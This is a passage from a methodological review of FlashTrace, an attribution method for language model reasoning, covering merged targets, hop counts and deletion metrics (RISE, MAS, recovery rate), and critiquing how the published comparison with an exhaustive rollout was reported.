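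A researcher can check this without extra model runs. The *FlashTrace* package returns the input scores for every hop and a list of "thinking ratios", which are presumably the values of $\rho$. Multiplying the ratios together gives the unresolved credit.

The credit left on reasoning tokens could be large. If 80% of the credit landed on reasoning tokens at every pass, 64% would remain after one hop, and it would take 13 hops to bring the remainder below 5%. In practice, the share landing on reasoning tokens should fall as the trace moves towards the prompt. On 100 examples from MoreHopQA, Pan and colleagues found that this share dropped between pass 0 and pass 1, and that the credit still on the reasoning had moved to earlier tokens. They write that they use one hop because dependencies in the reasoning are "often resolved within one step". In their supporting experiment, the deletion scores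 barely changed as they added hops.

Deletion scores can stabilize before all the credit has reached the prompt. In the example, *a* ranks above *b* after one hop and after two, so a test that removes tokens in order of rank would give the same result both times, even though *a*'s share of the credit assigned to the prompt rises from 66% to 76%. The missing credit belongs to the longest routes, so a short trace tends to undervalue facts that the model used early in a long derivation.

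Results from models that read images suggest that longer routes can matter. Yuan and colleagues varied a decay rate that governs how much credit passes through intermediate tokens, and their method worked best on all benchmarks at a rate of 1.0, which should mean no decay. They report that adding the same multi-hop procedure to IFR improved it as well. But these results don't show how many hops a text-only task requires. Liang and colleagues ran FlashTrace with one hop for deletion tests and three for evidence recovery, so the setting can vary with the measure even within one paper.

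### Scoring a sum instead of its parts

More hops can't repair errors that come from scoring the merged target. Suppose a source contributes *z* = (1, 0) to each of two targets, $y_1$ = (3, 1) and $y_2$ = (−3, 1):

| Target | Contribution | L1 norm before | L1 norm after subtraction | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ = (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| $y_2$ = (−3, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
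| $y_1 + y_2$ = (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 |

When the two targets are scored separately, the source receives credit for helping to form $y_1$, but summing the targets cancels their large first entries and removes that credit.

Merging targets can also give credit to a source that scores zero for each target separately. Suppose a source contributes (3, 0) to a target that ends up as (1, 1) because other contributions reduced the first entry. Subtracting the source gives (−2, 1), which has a larger norm than the target, so the proximity is zero. The source contributes nothing to a second target, (5, 1), so it scores zero there too. The two targets sum to (6, 2), and subtracting (3, 0) lowers the norm from 8 to 5, so the source scores 3 for the pair.

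These examples show that merging is harmless under two conditions. First, in every entry of the vectors, all the targets must have the same sign, and no contribution can be large enough to push its target past zero when subtracted. Second, the source must not oppose any of the targets overall. The changes in the norm then add up, so the score for the sum equals the sum of the separate scores. Errors can arise where the targets differ in sign. Transformer vectors tend to cluster in a few directions, so they may share many signs, which would keep the errors small. Nobody appears to have measured how often these conditions fail along a real piece of reasoning.

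The exhaustive rollout and FlashTrace can disagree even without cancellation, because the rollout rescales each target's scores before combining them, while FlashTrace combines the targets first. Suppose two sources *a* and *b* score 8 and 2 for one target, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another whose vector is a tenth as long. Rescaled separately and averaged, *a* gets 0.45 and *b* gets 0.55. If the raw scores add up in the merged target, they are 8.1 and 2.9, which rescale to 0.74 and 0.26. The ranking reverses because the longer vector dominates the sum. A longer vector isn't necessarily more important, since the model normalizes each vector before the next component uses it.

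Finally, a merged pass doesn't record which source mattered to which target. In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticised a similar loss in a method for attributing answers to retrieved documents. The method averages the hidden states of a target span and looks for document passages with similar averages, which they argued makes the representation too coarse. In one of their examples, a single sentence gives a company's earnings for 2012 and 2013, but each figure comes from a different document. They instead chose the two highest-scoring source tokens for each target token and took the union of these choices. The token-level results can be reused for any other span in the answer, as can those in the exhaustive table.

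Ding and colleagues' results don't show that averaging did much harm. On two datasets with human-labelled supporting passages, the basic union method performed about as well as averaging. It was consistently better only after they added grammatical information about related words. They also replaced similarity between hidden states with attention weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

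### Tests of the merged target

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that opposing vectors could partly cancel before scoring, but they report seeing no harm from it in practice and cite FlashTrace's consistent gains over other methods. Those gains don't measure how much cancellation occurred, because a method can lose some information and still outperform its rivals. A direct test would compare the scores for a merged target with the combined scores for the same targets taken separately, using the table that the exhaustive rollout already computes.

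They also tried attributing only the last token of the response, which avoids merging altogether. On HotpotQA this was much worse:

| Measure | FlashTrace | Last token only |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate (higher is better) | 0.384 | 0.161 |
| RISE (lower is better) | 0.033 | 0.214 |
| MAS (lower is better) | 0.128 | 0.354 |

The result is a good reason to explain the whole answer. It doesn't show that summing is the best way, since the comparison is with the last token, which may be only a full stop or the end of a surname. A test on 133 Python exercises supports the same narrow point. FlashTrace attributed the whole generated program and scored 0.013 on RISE, where lower is better, while IFR scored 0.710 from the last line. Averaging IFR over tokens gave 0.707, but Pan and colleagues describe both IFR baselines as attributing only the final line.

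Averaging the separate attributions of all the answer tokens is a closer alternative. Pan and colleagues note that their IFR baseline does this and that it recovered less evidence than FlashTrace. But their main results don't isolate the effect of merging, because FlashTrace, unlike IFR, also traced through the reasoning.

MoreHopQA allows a fairer comparison with IFR because FlashTrace was also run there without any hops. Neither method followed the reasoning in this test, so the main difference was whether the targets were merged before scoring, as in FlashTrace, or after, as in IFR. Merging first did slightly better, scoring 0.127 on RISE and 0.209 on MAS against 0.146 and 0.228 for IFR (lower is better). This suggests that departing from the separately computed scores doesn't always reduce faithfulness, though the comparison involves one dataset of 100 examples and no measure of spread.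 It also tests only the merging of answer tokens. Later hops merge hundreds of reasoning tokens, which gives the vectors many more chances to cancel.

Liang and colleagues designed DeltaTrace to give each token a signed, additive contribution to the response's score. This keeps the negative contributions that the floor in the proximity score discards. With Qwen3 8B on MoreHopQA, DeltaTrace scored 0.059 on RISE against FlashTrace's 0.111, and 0.117 on MAS against 0.197 (lower is better on both). On a retrieval task with two queries, it recovered 78% of the evidence against FlashTrace's 56%. With the newer Qwen3.5 9B, FlashTrace did better on one measure, RISE on the retrieval task, scoring 0.094 against 0.112. The two methods differ in many ways, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from keeping signs, but they suggest that FlashTrace's scores can be improved.

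### Diffuse evidence and structural tokens

Pan and colleagues expect FlashTrace to work best when a few clearly separated tokens contain the evidence, as in questions about named people and places. It does less well when many tokens each contribute a little, because the merged target mixes their contributions and the scores spread so thinly that important tokens can fall outside the top ranks. For example, a question about the tone of a long letter may depend on dozens of words that each matter only slightly.

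In the retrieval tests with a context of 1,024 tokens, FlashTrace recovered 48% of the evidence when the prompt asked for two numbers, 41% when it asked for four and 7.5% when it asked for eight. Each number has its own source, but FlashTrace merges them all into one target. Merging can't be the only cause of the drop, because IFR scored the answer tokens separately and its recovery still fell from 47% to 1.2%. The evidence also takes up more of the prompt with eight numbers, which makes it harder to fit into the top 10% of tokens.

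Another problem is that structural tokens, such as punctuation, connecting words and formatting marks, can receive more credit than their meaning warrants. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the tokens' part in the residual stream that feeds the target. Summing may make it worse. If a comma adds a similar vector to every target, its contributions reinforce one another, while those of a meaningful word may point in different directions and partly cancel.

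Pan and colleagues describe both problems without measuring how often they occur. They advise treating FlashTrace's scores as "coarse localizations" when the evidence is diffuse or the dependencies are subtle, and using the exhaustive rollout when a task needs finer precision. The rollout keeps the targets separate, but it uses the same proximity scores. They didn't test whether it handles diffuse evidence or structural tokens better.

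## How to measure the faithfulness that is lost

A fast method can fall short of the exhaustive rollout in two ways. Its scores may predict the model's behaviour less accurately, which deletion tests can measure. Or they may predict it equally well but give high scores to different tokens, which a researcher can detect only by comparing the two methods' scores directly.

### The deletion test

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the test for image classifiers in *RISE* (2018). They set pixels to zero in order of importance, a few at a time, and recorded the classifier's output after each step. Pan and colleagues adapted the procedure to text:

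1. Sort the input tokens by attribution score, highest first.
2. Replace the top 5% with a neutral token, such as the padding token that normally fills unused space.
3. Run the model on the altered prompt followed by its original reasoning and answer, and record the probability it assigns to that original text.
4. Mask the next 5% and repeat until nothing in the prompt is left, which takes 20 runs.
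5. Average the 20 probabilities.

With $p_k$ as the probability after step *k* and *N* as the number of steps, the RISE deletion score is

$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the researcher masks one at a time. The probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so RISE is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. With a worse ranking, the researcher would mask unimportant tokens first. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, RISE would be 0.55.

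Two details of the procedure are easy to get wrong. Pan and colleagues describe each step as masking 5% of the remaining tokens, but the 20 equal steps they list each mask 5% of the whole prompt. Masking 5% of the remainder each time would leave 36% of the prompt intact after 20 steps. The original algorithm also includes the unmasked input and takes the area under the curve. If straight lines join the points, the four-token example scores 0.325 instead of 0.2. For a curve that runs from 1 to 0 in 20 steps, the two conventions differ by 0.025. This difference cancels when one method's score is subtracted from another's, but it changes any percentage calculated from the scores.

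The probability in step 3 covers the reasoning as well as the answer. This avoids perturbation's problem with written reasoning, because masking "X1 = 4821" makes the first appearance of 4821 in the reasoning much less likely. But 2,000 reasoning tokens outweigh a five-token answer, so the test mostly measures whether the model would have reasoned in the same words. A prompt token that changes only the answer has little effect on the result.

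The joint probability of a long text is also extremely small. If a model gives each of 2,000 tokens a probability of 0.99, the whole text has a probability of about two in a billion. Pan and colleagues define their target as this joint probability but report RISE scores between about 0.01 and 0.7, so they presumably rescaled it, though they don't explain how.

### Adding the size of the scores

RISE depends only on the order of the tokens. A method that gives one token 97% of the credit gets the same score as one that gives it 40%, provided that they rank the tokens identically. MAS, which Walker, Simon and colleagues proposed in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024), adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the changes in probability:

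$$\text{MAS} = \text{RISE} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| p_k - r_k \right|$$

Here $r_k$ is the share of the total attribution score that belongs to tokens still unmasked after step *k*. If masking some tokens removes 80% of the score, the probability should fall by 80% too. In the four-token example, suppose the tokens have shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05:

| Tokens masked | Probability | Share still unmasked | Difference | Share already masked | Difference |
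|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The differences from the unmasked share average 0.0125, which gives a MAS of 0.2125. Pan and colleagues' printed formula instead uses the share already masked, so the differences average 0.6125 and the MAS is 0.8125, even though the scores track the probability almost perfectly.

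The printed formula is almost certainly a mistake. Walker and colleagues define the deletion version with the unmasked share, as do *Tracing the Evidence* and *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for image classifiers. Pan and colleagues' scores also can't have come from the printed formula. Masking runs in 20 equal steps, highest scores first, so the share already masked is at least 5% after one step, 10% after two, and so on, for an average of at least 52.5%. The printed MAS can't be lower than that average, but every MAS score they report for FlashTrace is below 0.525, and most are below 0.25. They probably used the standard version. Anyone reproducing the scores should take the formula from the experiment code, which the *FlashTrace* documentation places in a separate folder.

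Walker and colleagues also rescale the probability curve to run from 1 to 0 and prevent it from rising. *FRInGe* prevents rises by replacing each value with the lowest one so far. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.1 and 0 would become 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and their average would fall from 0.325 to 0.275. Removing the rises hides cases where masking a token made the original text more likely, and those cases are useful evidence that the ranking is wrong.

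Rescaling can magnify noise when the prompt hardly affects the answer. If a model names Paris as the capital of France whatever the researcher masks, rescaling stretches a tiny change in probability to fill the range from 1 to 0. *FRInGe* therefore excludes images on which the classifier's confidence is hardly higher than on a blurred copy. The rule doesn't depend on the attribution method, so it can't favour one method over another. A comparison of text attribution methods could apply a similar rule.

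MAS can detect some losses that RISE misses. Adding 0.25 to each of the four scores and rescaling them gives shares of 0.375, 0.275, 0.2 and 0.15. The order is unchanged and RISE stays at 0.2, but MAS rises from 0.2125 to 0.281. A fast method that spread its credit too evenly would show this pattern. Walker and colleagues also found MAS more consistent from image to image. They scored three attribution methods on each of 5,000 images and measured how reliably each test put the methods in the same order, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the deletion version of RISE scored between 0.12 and 0.38, and the deletion version of MAS scored between 0.50 and 0.68. This doesn't establish that MAS is more accurate, because a test that always rated concentrated scores as better would also be very consistent, even on prompts where the evidence was diffuse.

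### Recovery rate

The recovery rate doesn't require any masking, but the researcher must know where the evidence is. Let *G* be the set of evidence tokens and *T* the 10% of input tokens with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|G|}$$

If a 1,000-token prompt contains 40 evidence tokens and 30 of them are among the 100 highest-scored, the recovery rate is 75%. When evidence takes up more than a tenth of the prompt, even a perfect ranking recovers less than 100% of it. With 160 evidence tokens, for example, the maximum is 62.5%, so the maximum should be reported with the result.

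A random ranking recovers 10% on average, but IFR recovered only 1.2% when the prompt asked for eight numbers. Something must therefore have pushed the evidence down the ranking, probably the question and instructions.

The measure also ignores order within the top 10%. If a fast method moved the evidence from the first 40 places to the last 40 of the top 100, the measure would show no loss, but a user who looked only at the first ten tokens would see none of the evidence.

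### What can mislead a deletion test

A prompt made largely of padding tokens is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the probability of the original text may fall even if the masked tokens contained nothing the model needed. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) treats this as a fundamental limitation of incremental deletion. It affects most of the RISE average, since half the prompt is already masked after ten of the 20 steps.

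The objection is weaker when a researcher is comparing two methods. Both are tested with the same model, prompt and mask token, so much of the disruption is common to both and cancels when their scores are subtracted. It doesn't cancel if one method ranks disruptive tokens higher. Masking a formatting marker can badly disrupt the model's output without removing any evidence, and FlashTrace sometimes gives such structural tokens too much credit. This mistake could improve FlashTrace's score on the deletion test. To check, the researcher can mask punctuation and formatting first, then everything else in random order. If this ranking scores nearly as well as the attribution methods, the test is mostly measuring disruption.

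Another approach is to retrain the model on inputs without their highest-scored features, so that it has been trained on inputs with gaps. Walker and colleagues decided against this because it needs a lot of data and a separate model. It would be even less practical for a large language model, and the result would describe the retrained model instead of the original.

Natural replacements take less compute. ReAGent, one of the attribution methods that Walker and Ewetz tested, swaps words for alternatives predicted by a second language model to keep the input realistic. A deletion test could do the same, changing "X1 = 4821" to "X1 = 7306" instead of leaving a gap. But a good predictor may restore what the test was meant to remove. If the missing word follows "The capital of France is", the replacement will probably be "Paris".

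The choice of mask token can also affect the results. Pan and colleagues give the padding token as their example, while Walker and Ewetz used end-of-sequence tokens. An end-of-sequence token normally marks the end of a document, so the model may treat what follows as the start of an unrelated text. With padding tokens, results can depend on whether the software lets the model attend to them or hides them.

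Walker and colleagues measured how the choice of mask affects results on images. They ranked three attribution methods with black pixels as the mask, then with random values, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. For the deletion version of RISE it ranged from 0.05 to 0.37, so changing the mask often changed which method looked best. For MAS it ranged from 0.47 to 0.68. Language models may be less sensitive to the mask than image classifiers, and rankings of only three methods can change easily. Still, these correlations are low enough that a small difference found with one mask token should be checked with another. If the fast method loses about the same amount of faithfulness with both, the choice of mask probably doesn't explain the loss.

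Step size also affects what the test can detect. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026), which examines where two public implementations of the RISE test can vary, leaves the number of features masked per step as a setting. In a 1,000-token prompt, a 5% step masks 50 tokens at once. The three assignments in the X3 example would all fit in the first step, so a method that ranked them first would get the same score as one that ranked them between 30th and 50th. Large steps could therefore hide errors in FlashTrace, because merging targets is most likely to blur fine distinctions between tokens.

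Pan and colleagues chose large steps to save time, since masking one token at a time would take 1,000 runs instead of 20. A compromise is to start with small steps and enlarge them, masking 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens before moving to 5% of the prompt. The points are then unevenly spaced, so the researcher has to calculate the area under the curve instead of taking a plain average. Publishing the curve as well would show whether the methods differ at the top of the ranking, which users see, or only after most of the prompt is masked.

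### Probabilities, logarithms and scores from different models

Equal changes in probability don't always mean equal changes in the model's preference. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 are both 0.09, but in log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), they are 2.4 and 0.36. A test based on log-odds therefore gives the first fall nearly seven times the weight of the second, instead of the equal weight it would have in a test based on probability.

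For long outputs, the test may fail to distinguish between rankings if it uses probabilities instead of log-probabilities. Suppose the log-probability of the original text starts at −10 and falls to −20, −60 and −110 as the researcher masks more of the prompt. After the first step the text has only 0.005% of its original probability, so the probability curve is flat near zero and almost any ranking would score close to zero. Rescaling the log-probabilities to run from 1 to 0 gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0 for the three steps, which preserves the differences between them.

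Logarithms also have a weakness, because a single token can dominate the result. If masking lowers one token's probability from 0.5 to one in a billion, the log-probability of the whole text falls by 20, as much as if 200 tokens had each lost about 10% of their probability. Probabilities are bounded, which limits such effects in short answers. Reporting both scales requires no extra model runs.

Scores from different models are harder to compare. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages how far the output has fallen, instead of how much is left as RISE does, so AOPC equals 1 − RISE if the curve starts at 1. Using toy models, *Normalized AOPC* (2024) showed that a model's inner workings affect the highest and lowest AOPC scores that any ranking can reach.

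Suppose one model needs all four tokens of a prompt. Its probability drops to 0 when the first token is removed, so every ranking gets a RISE of 0. A second model needs any one of the four. Its probabilities are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so every ranking gets 0.75. The difference in RISE comes from the models, not from the quality of the attribution.

*Normalized AOPC* corrects for this by measuring where a score falls between the two limits:

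$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The correction shows how much a gap between two methods matters, though on a single prompt and model it can't change which one scores better. A loss of 0.02 is 2.5% of the range if the possible RISE scores on a prompt run from 0.05 to 0.85, but 40% if they run from 0.10 to 0.15. Finding the limits of the range takes a lot of computation, as the paper acknowledges. Even if the prompt is divided into only 20 blocks, there are about a million combinations of blocks to mask. Scoring many random rankings takes less computation and gives a rough idea of the range, though it will usually miss the extremes.

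The same method can score very differently even on the same model and dataset. For perturbation without chaining, using Qwen 3 8B on MoreHopQA, Walker and Ewetz report a RISE of 0.305 over 500 examples in their main results and 0.241 over 100 examples in a later test. The gap is nearly five times its standard error, too large to be chance if both sets were random samples. A fast method and its reference should therefore run on the same examples with the same code, and a score copied from another paper is a poor substitute.

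Finally, a test loses some of its value once researchers use it to design the method. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, asked why the metrics that judge attributions aren't also used to generate them. Doing so is a sensible way to improve the score, but that score is then no longer independent evidence. A milder version of the problem arises when researchers choose the number of hops by its deletion score. They should choose it on separate examples and test the result with a measure they didn't use for tuning.

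### Whether two methods pick the same tokens

Two methods can be equally faithful on average and still give different explanations. Suppose a prompt states a fact twice and the model can use either copy. The rollout ranks the first copy highest, and the fast method ranks the second copy highest. Masking either copy alone changes the output little, and masking both removes the fact, so the two deletion curves can be identical even though the methods point the user to different sentences.

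Pan and colleagues tested IFR and FlashTrace on a variable-tracking task with a chain of four links. IFR scored 0.102 on RISE and FlashTrace 0.110, so by this test they were almost equally faithful. But IFR recovered only 25% of the evidence, while FlashTrace recovered 76%, so the two methods must have ranked very different tokens highly. One likely reason their RISE scores were still close is that masking the question disrupts the output about as much as masking the assignments that answer it.

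*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared the most important features chosen by popular attribution methods, including their order and signs, and found that the methods often disagreed. This doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because methods built on different principles may measure different things. For example, a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a feature, while masking measures the effect of removing it. But FlashTrace and the exhaustive rollout both use proximity scores to trace the same influence, so any disagreement between them comes from the merging of targets, the limited number of hops or some other difference in implementation.

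Rank correlation is the most familiar way to measure agreement. If $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks that two methods give token *i*, and there are *n* tokens without ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Swapping the top two of four tokens gives a correlation of 0.8. But on a long prompt, this measure can be badly misleading. Suppose the rollout ranks ten evidence tokens in the first ten places out of 1,000, and the fast method puts them in places 501 to 510 but keeps all the other tokens in the same order. The correlation is still 0.985, because it depends mostly on the other 990 tokens, even though the fast method has left no evidence tokens in the top 500.

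Top-*k* overlap avoids this by comparing only the highest-scored tokens. It is the share of the reference's top *k* tokens that are also in the fast method's top *k*, and in this example it is zero for *k* = 10. The natural choice of *k* is the number of tokens a user will see, which is ten in the *FlashTrace* quick-start example. A single cutoff can separate two nearly tied tokens, so it helps to report several values of *k*. Token-level overlap can also be too strict. If the rollout picks "Martha" and the fast method picks "Coolidge" in the same sentence, a reader would hardly call that a disagreement, so overlap between the top sentences is worth reporting too.

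Neither measure uses the size of the scores. To include it, a researcher can rescale each method's input scores to sum to one, add up the absolute differences between the two sets, and halve the total. The result is the share of credit that the methods assign to different tokens. In the earlier example with prompt tokens *a* and *b*, *a* has 76% of the credit after the exhaustive rollout and 66% after a one-hop trace, so the methods assign about 10% of the credit to different tokens, although the ranking is the same.

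Researchers should calculate all these measures and the difference in RISE for each prompt before averaging. An average loss of 0.01 could mean that the fast method is 0.01 worse on every prompt, or that it matches the rollout on 95 prompts out of 100 and is 0.2 worse on the other five. Gains and losses can also cancel out. If the rollout scores 0.1 on one prompt and 0.3 on another, while the fast method scores 0.3 and 0.1, their averages are equal even though they differ by 0.2 on each prompt.

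Agreement with the rollout also needs a baseline, such as direct IFR. If FlashTrace and direct IFR each share seven of their top ten tokens with the rollout, FlashTrace's overlap would come from the parts of the ranking that are easy to get right. Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with the rollout only on average RISE and MAS, so their results don't show how often the two methods choose the same tokens.

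## The published comparison on MoreHopQA and the claim that the methods match

Pan and colleagues tested the exhaustive rollout in only one experiment, on MoreHopQA. This dataset takes questions that require two facts and adds a step of arithmetic, symbol manipulation or common sense. A question about someone's date of birth, for example, might become a question about the date one week later. Qwen-3 8B Instruct wrote the reasoning and the answers, and Pan and colleagues randomly picked 100 of the questions it answered correctly. They applied IFR to each reasoning token separately for the rollout, and ran FlashTrace with one hop.

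| Method | Time (seconds) | RISE (lower is better) | MAS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive rollout | 11.2 | 0.116 | 0.193 |
| FlashTrace | 0.72 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| Change | 15.6 times faster | 0.012 worse (printed as 10.2%) | 0.012 worse (printed as 6.4%) |

FlashTrace's losses on RISE and MAS aren't independent evidence, because MAS includes RISE. The penalty MAS adds for the sizes of the scores is 0.077 for both methods, so FlashTrace's scores seem to have tracked the response about as well as the rollout's did. FlashTrace did worse on both metrics because it put the tokens in a slightly worse order.

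Liang and colleagues describe FlashTrace's deletion test in more detail than the FlashTrace paper does. The test masks prompt tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, adds up the log-probabilities of the whole response, and rescales the sum so that the original prompt gives 1 and the fully masked prompt gives 0. If the comparison with the rollout used the same test, an average of 11.6% of the difference between those two extremes remained as tokens were masked according to the rollout's ranking, compared with 12.8% for FlashTrace's ranking.

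The test also joins its 21 points with straight lines, which adds a fixed 0.025 to both scores. Without this addition, the same loss of 0.012 would be 13% instead of 10%.

Pan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, standard deviations or scores for individual questions. The number of questions is also slightly uncertain, because their released data contain 95 MoreHopQA examples, not 100. Liang and colleagues list averages for those 95 examples, and these round to the published scores on both measures for all six methods in the main MoreHopQA results. The published averages therefore probably cover 95 questions, though the rollout's average could still cover 100.

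The experiment also omits conditions where the loss might be larger. Pan and colleagues repeated some of their other tests on Llama 3.1 8B, but not this one. They consider questions about named entities favourable to FlashTrace, and MoreHopQA has many. They didn't compare the methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, or on the retrieval tasks where recovery rates would show whether both methods find the same evidence. MoreHopQA has no token-level evidence labels, but people have marked the supporting paragraphs for each step, so a coarser recovery test would have been possible there.

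### "Matches" and "from hours to seconds"

Pan and colleagues write in the main text that FlashTrace "matches the performance of this dense baseline". They repeat the claim in the caption of their results and add that FlashTrace cuts the runtime "from hours to seconds". But the rollout took 11.2 seconds. If that is the time per question, all 100 questions would take about 19 minutes.

The phrase does fit integrated gradients, which can take hours on long generations. Pan and colleagues also write that naive tracing takes hours for "just a few hundred tokens" of reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with 11.2 seconds, unless the MoreHopQA reasoning was very short or they meant a slower underlying method.

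Their paper contains several speedups, each from a different test:

| Slower method | What it attributed | Its time | FlashTrace's time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive rollout | MoreHopQA answers, traced through the reasoning | 11.2 s | 0.72 s | 15.6 times |
| IFR | 5,000 generated tokens, one at a time | over 38 min | under 20 s | over 130 times |
| IFR | HotpotQA answers, 2,048 tokens of context | 5.10 s | 3.58 s | 1.4 times |
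| IFR | HotpotQA answers, 4,096 tokens of context | 12.71 s | 9.12 s | 1.4 times |

Only the first row compares FlashTrace with the exhaustive rollout. The abstract combines the 130-fold speedup with a claim of superior faithfulness, but the faithfulness results come from other experiments with much shorter targets. In the HotpotQA tests, where FlashTrace's speed advantage was small, it was more faithful than IFR, with RISE scores of 0.036 against 0.059 at 2,048 tokens and 0.025 against 0.040 at 4,096 (lower is better).

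The first two rows are also hard to reconcile. In the 5,000-token test, IFR took about 0.46 seconds per generated token. At that rate, 11.2 seconds would cover only about 25 tokens. Each token takes less time in a shorter text, but the gap is wide enough that the rollout probably either ran on short reasoning or used a more efficient implementation, such as one that fills in the whole table at once. With a similarly efficient implementation of IFR, the 130-fold speedup might have been smaller.

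FlashTrace's running time also suggests that the texts were short, since it took 0.72 seconds, a fifth of what it needed with 2,048 tokens of context. When the reasoning is longer, FlashTrace merges more vectors into each target, so the loss measured here may not apply. Pan and colleagues found that FlashTrace's MAS stayed stable as the reasoning grew longer, but they compared it with other fast methods, not with the rollout.

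### The same standard for gains and losses

One way to judge whether a difference of 0.012 is small is to look at differences that Pan and colleagues treat as improvements:

| Comparison | Change in RISE | Change in MAS | Their description |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace instead of the rollout, MoreHopQA | 0.012 worse | 0.012 worse | "matches" |
| One hop instead of none, MoreHopQA | 0.001 worse | 0.004 better | "significantly improves faithfulness" |
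| FlashTrace instead of IFR, MATH | 0.006 better | 0.044 better | "superior faithfulness" |
| FlashTrace instead of IFR, MoreHopQA | 0.018 better | 0.023 better | "superior faithfulness" |

If a difference of 0.012 counts as a match, one hop has no measurable benefit on MoreHopQA, and FlashTrace and IFR match by RISE on MATH and on seven of the 11 long-context tasks. If a difference of 0.004 or 0.006 counts as an improvement, FlashTrace is worse than the rollout.

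On MAS, FlashTrace scored worse than IFR on six of the 11 long-context tasks, so the results lack the consistency that could make small differences convincing. The losses ranged from 0.006 to 0.023, and four of the six were on retrieval tasks in which the prompt asked for two or four items. FlashTrace's clearest advantage was on HotpotQA, where it led by 0.041 on RISE and 0.038 on MAS.

Pan and colleagues have a reasonable case for writing "matches", though the word suggests that nothing was lost and they never state how large a loss they would have accepted. They print the loss next to the speedup, where any reader can see it. In an appendix, they describe an "efficiency-precision trade-off" and suggest using the exhaustive rollout as well when a task needs fine-grained precision. FlashTrace is also much closer to the rollout than most of its rivals. On MoreHopQA, perturbation, ReAGent,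 context length probing and AttnLRP scored between 0.249 and 0.286 on RISE. The best of these was 0.121 behind FlashTrace, about ten times FlashTrace's distance from the rollout. For someone choosing among these methods, FlashTrace is a good substitute for the rollout.

### What the reasoning hop contributes

Pan and colleagues take the close scores as a sign that FlashTrace captures the critical routes that information takes through the reasoning. Their results with different numbers of hops, also on MoreHopQA, cast doubt on this explanation. The table below shows these results beside theirs for IFR and the exhaustive rollout.

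| Method | How it treats the reasoning | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | Doesn't trace through it | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace, no hops | Doesn't trace through it | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| FlashTrace, 1 hop | Merges its tokens | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| FlashTrace, 2 hops | Merges its tokens | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| FlashTrace, 3 hops | Merges its tokens | 0.133 | 0.209 |
| Exhaustive rollout | Attributes its tokens separately | 0.116 | 0.193 |

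A score close to the rollout's isn't evidence that FlashTrace traced the same routes through the reasoning. With no hops, FlashTrace leaves out all of those routes, yet its RISE differs from the rollout's by only 0.011. Adding one hop changes the RISE gap to 0.012 and narrows the MAS gap from 0.016 to 0.012.

Tracing through the reasoning seems to help when each token is attributed separately. The rollout, which adds this tracing to IFR, lowered RISE from 0.146 to 0.116. FlashTrace achieves 0.018 of that 0.030 reduction, but its reduction was already slightly larger before its first hop, when it had merged only the answer tokens.

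The gap in RISE between FlashTrace and the rollout grew from 0.012 with one hop to 0.017 with three. If FlashTrace's main problem were stopping too early, more hops should have narrowed the gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that noise builds up in the scores. A likely source is the merging of the reasoning tokens, which every hop after the first pass repeats. The evidence is limited because these differences are small and reported without any measure of spread.

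The number of hops the rollout followed is unknown. If it followed only one, stopping early can't explain any of the gap, because FlashTrace stopped at the same point. If it followed every route, as the description implies, the gap could reflect both merging and stopping early. Pan and colleagues could separate the two effects by running the rollout with one hop and again with all of them, which would need no extra attribution passes if they kept the table. They could also merge the answer tokens while keeping the reasoning tokens separate, to see whether FlashTrace's gain from merging the answer can be added to the rollout's gain from tracing.

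The one consistent benefit of hops is a smaller difference between MAS and RISE, which falls from 0.082 without hops to 0.077 with one and 0.076 with two. The sizes of the scores therefore track the model's response a little better, even though the ranking gets slightly worse. This could matter to a user who reads the scores as shares of responsibility, but it would make little difference to one who looks only at the ten highest-ranked tokens.

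Pan and colleagues describe this result much more strongly than the numbers justify. In the appendix that reports the test, they write that direct attribution "performs poorly" and that one hop improves it significantly, but they report no significance test. In the abstract on the website of ICML, the conference that accepted the paper, they write that a single hop "substantially improves faithfulness", while the abstract in the paper has only "improves". The examples in the *FlashTrace* documentation use one hop, so many users will probably run the method with this setting.

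### Whether the rollout is an upper bound

Pan and colleagues call the rollout a theoretical upper bound on approximation quality. Readers could easily take this to mean the rollout is the most faithful attribution available. DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, provides a way to test that reading.

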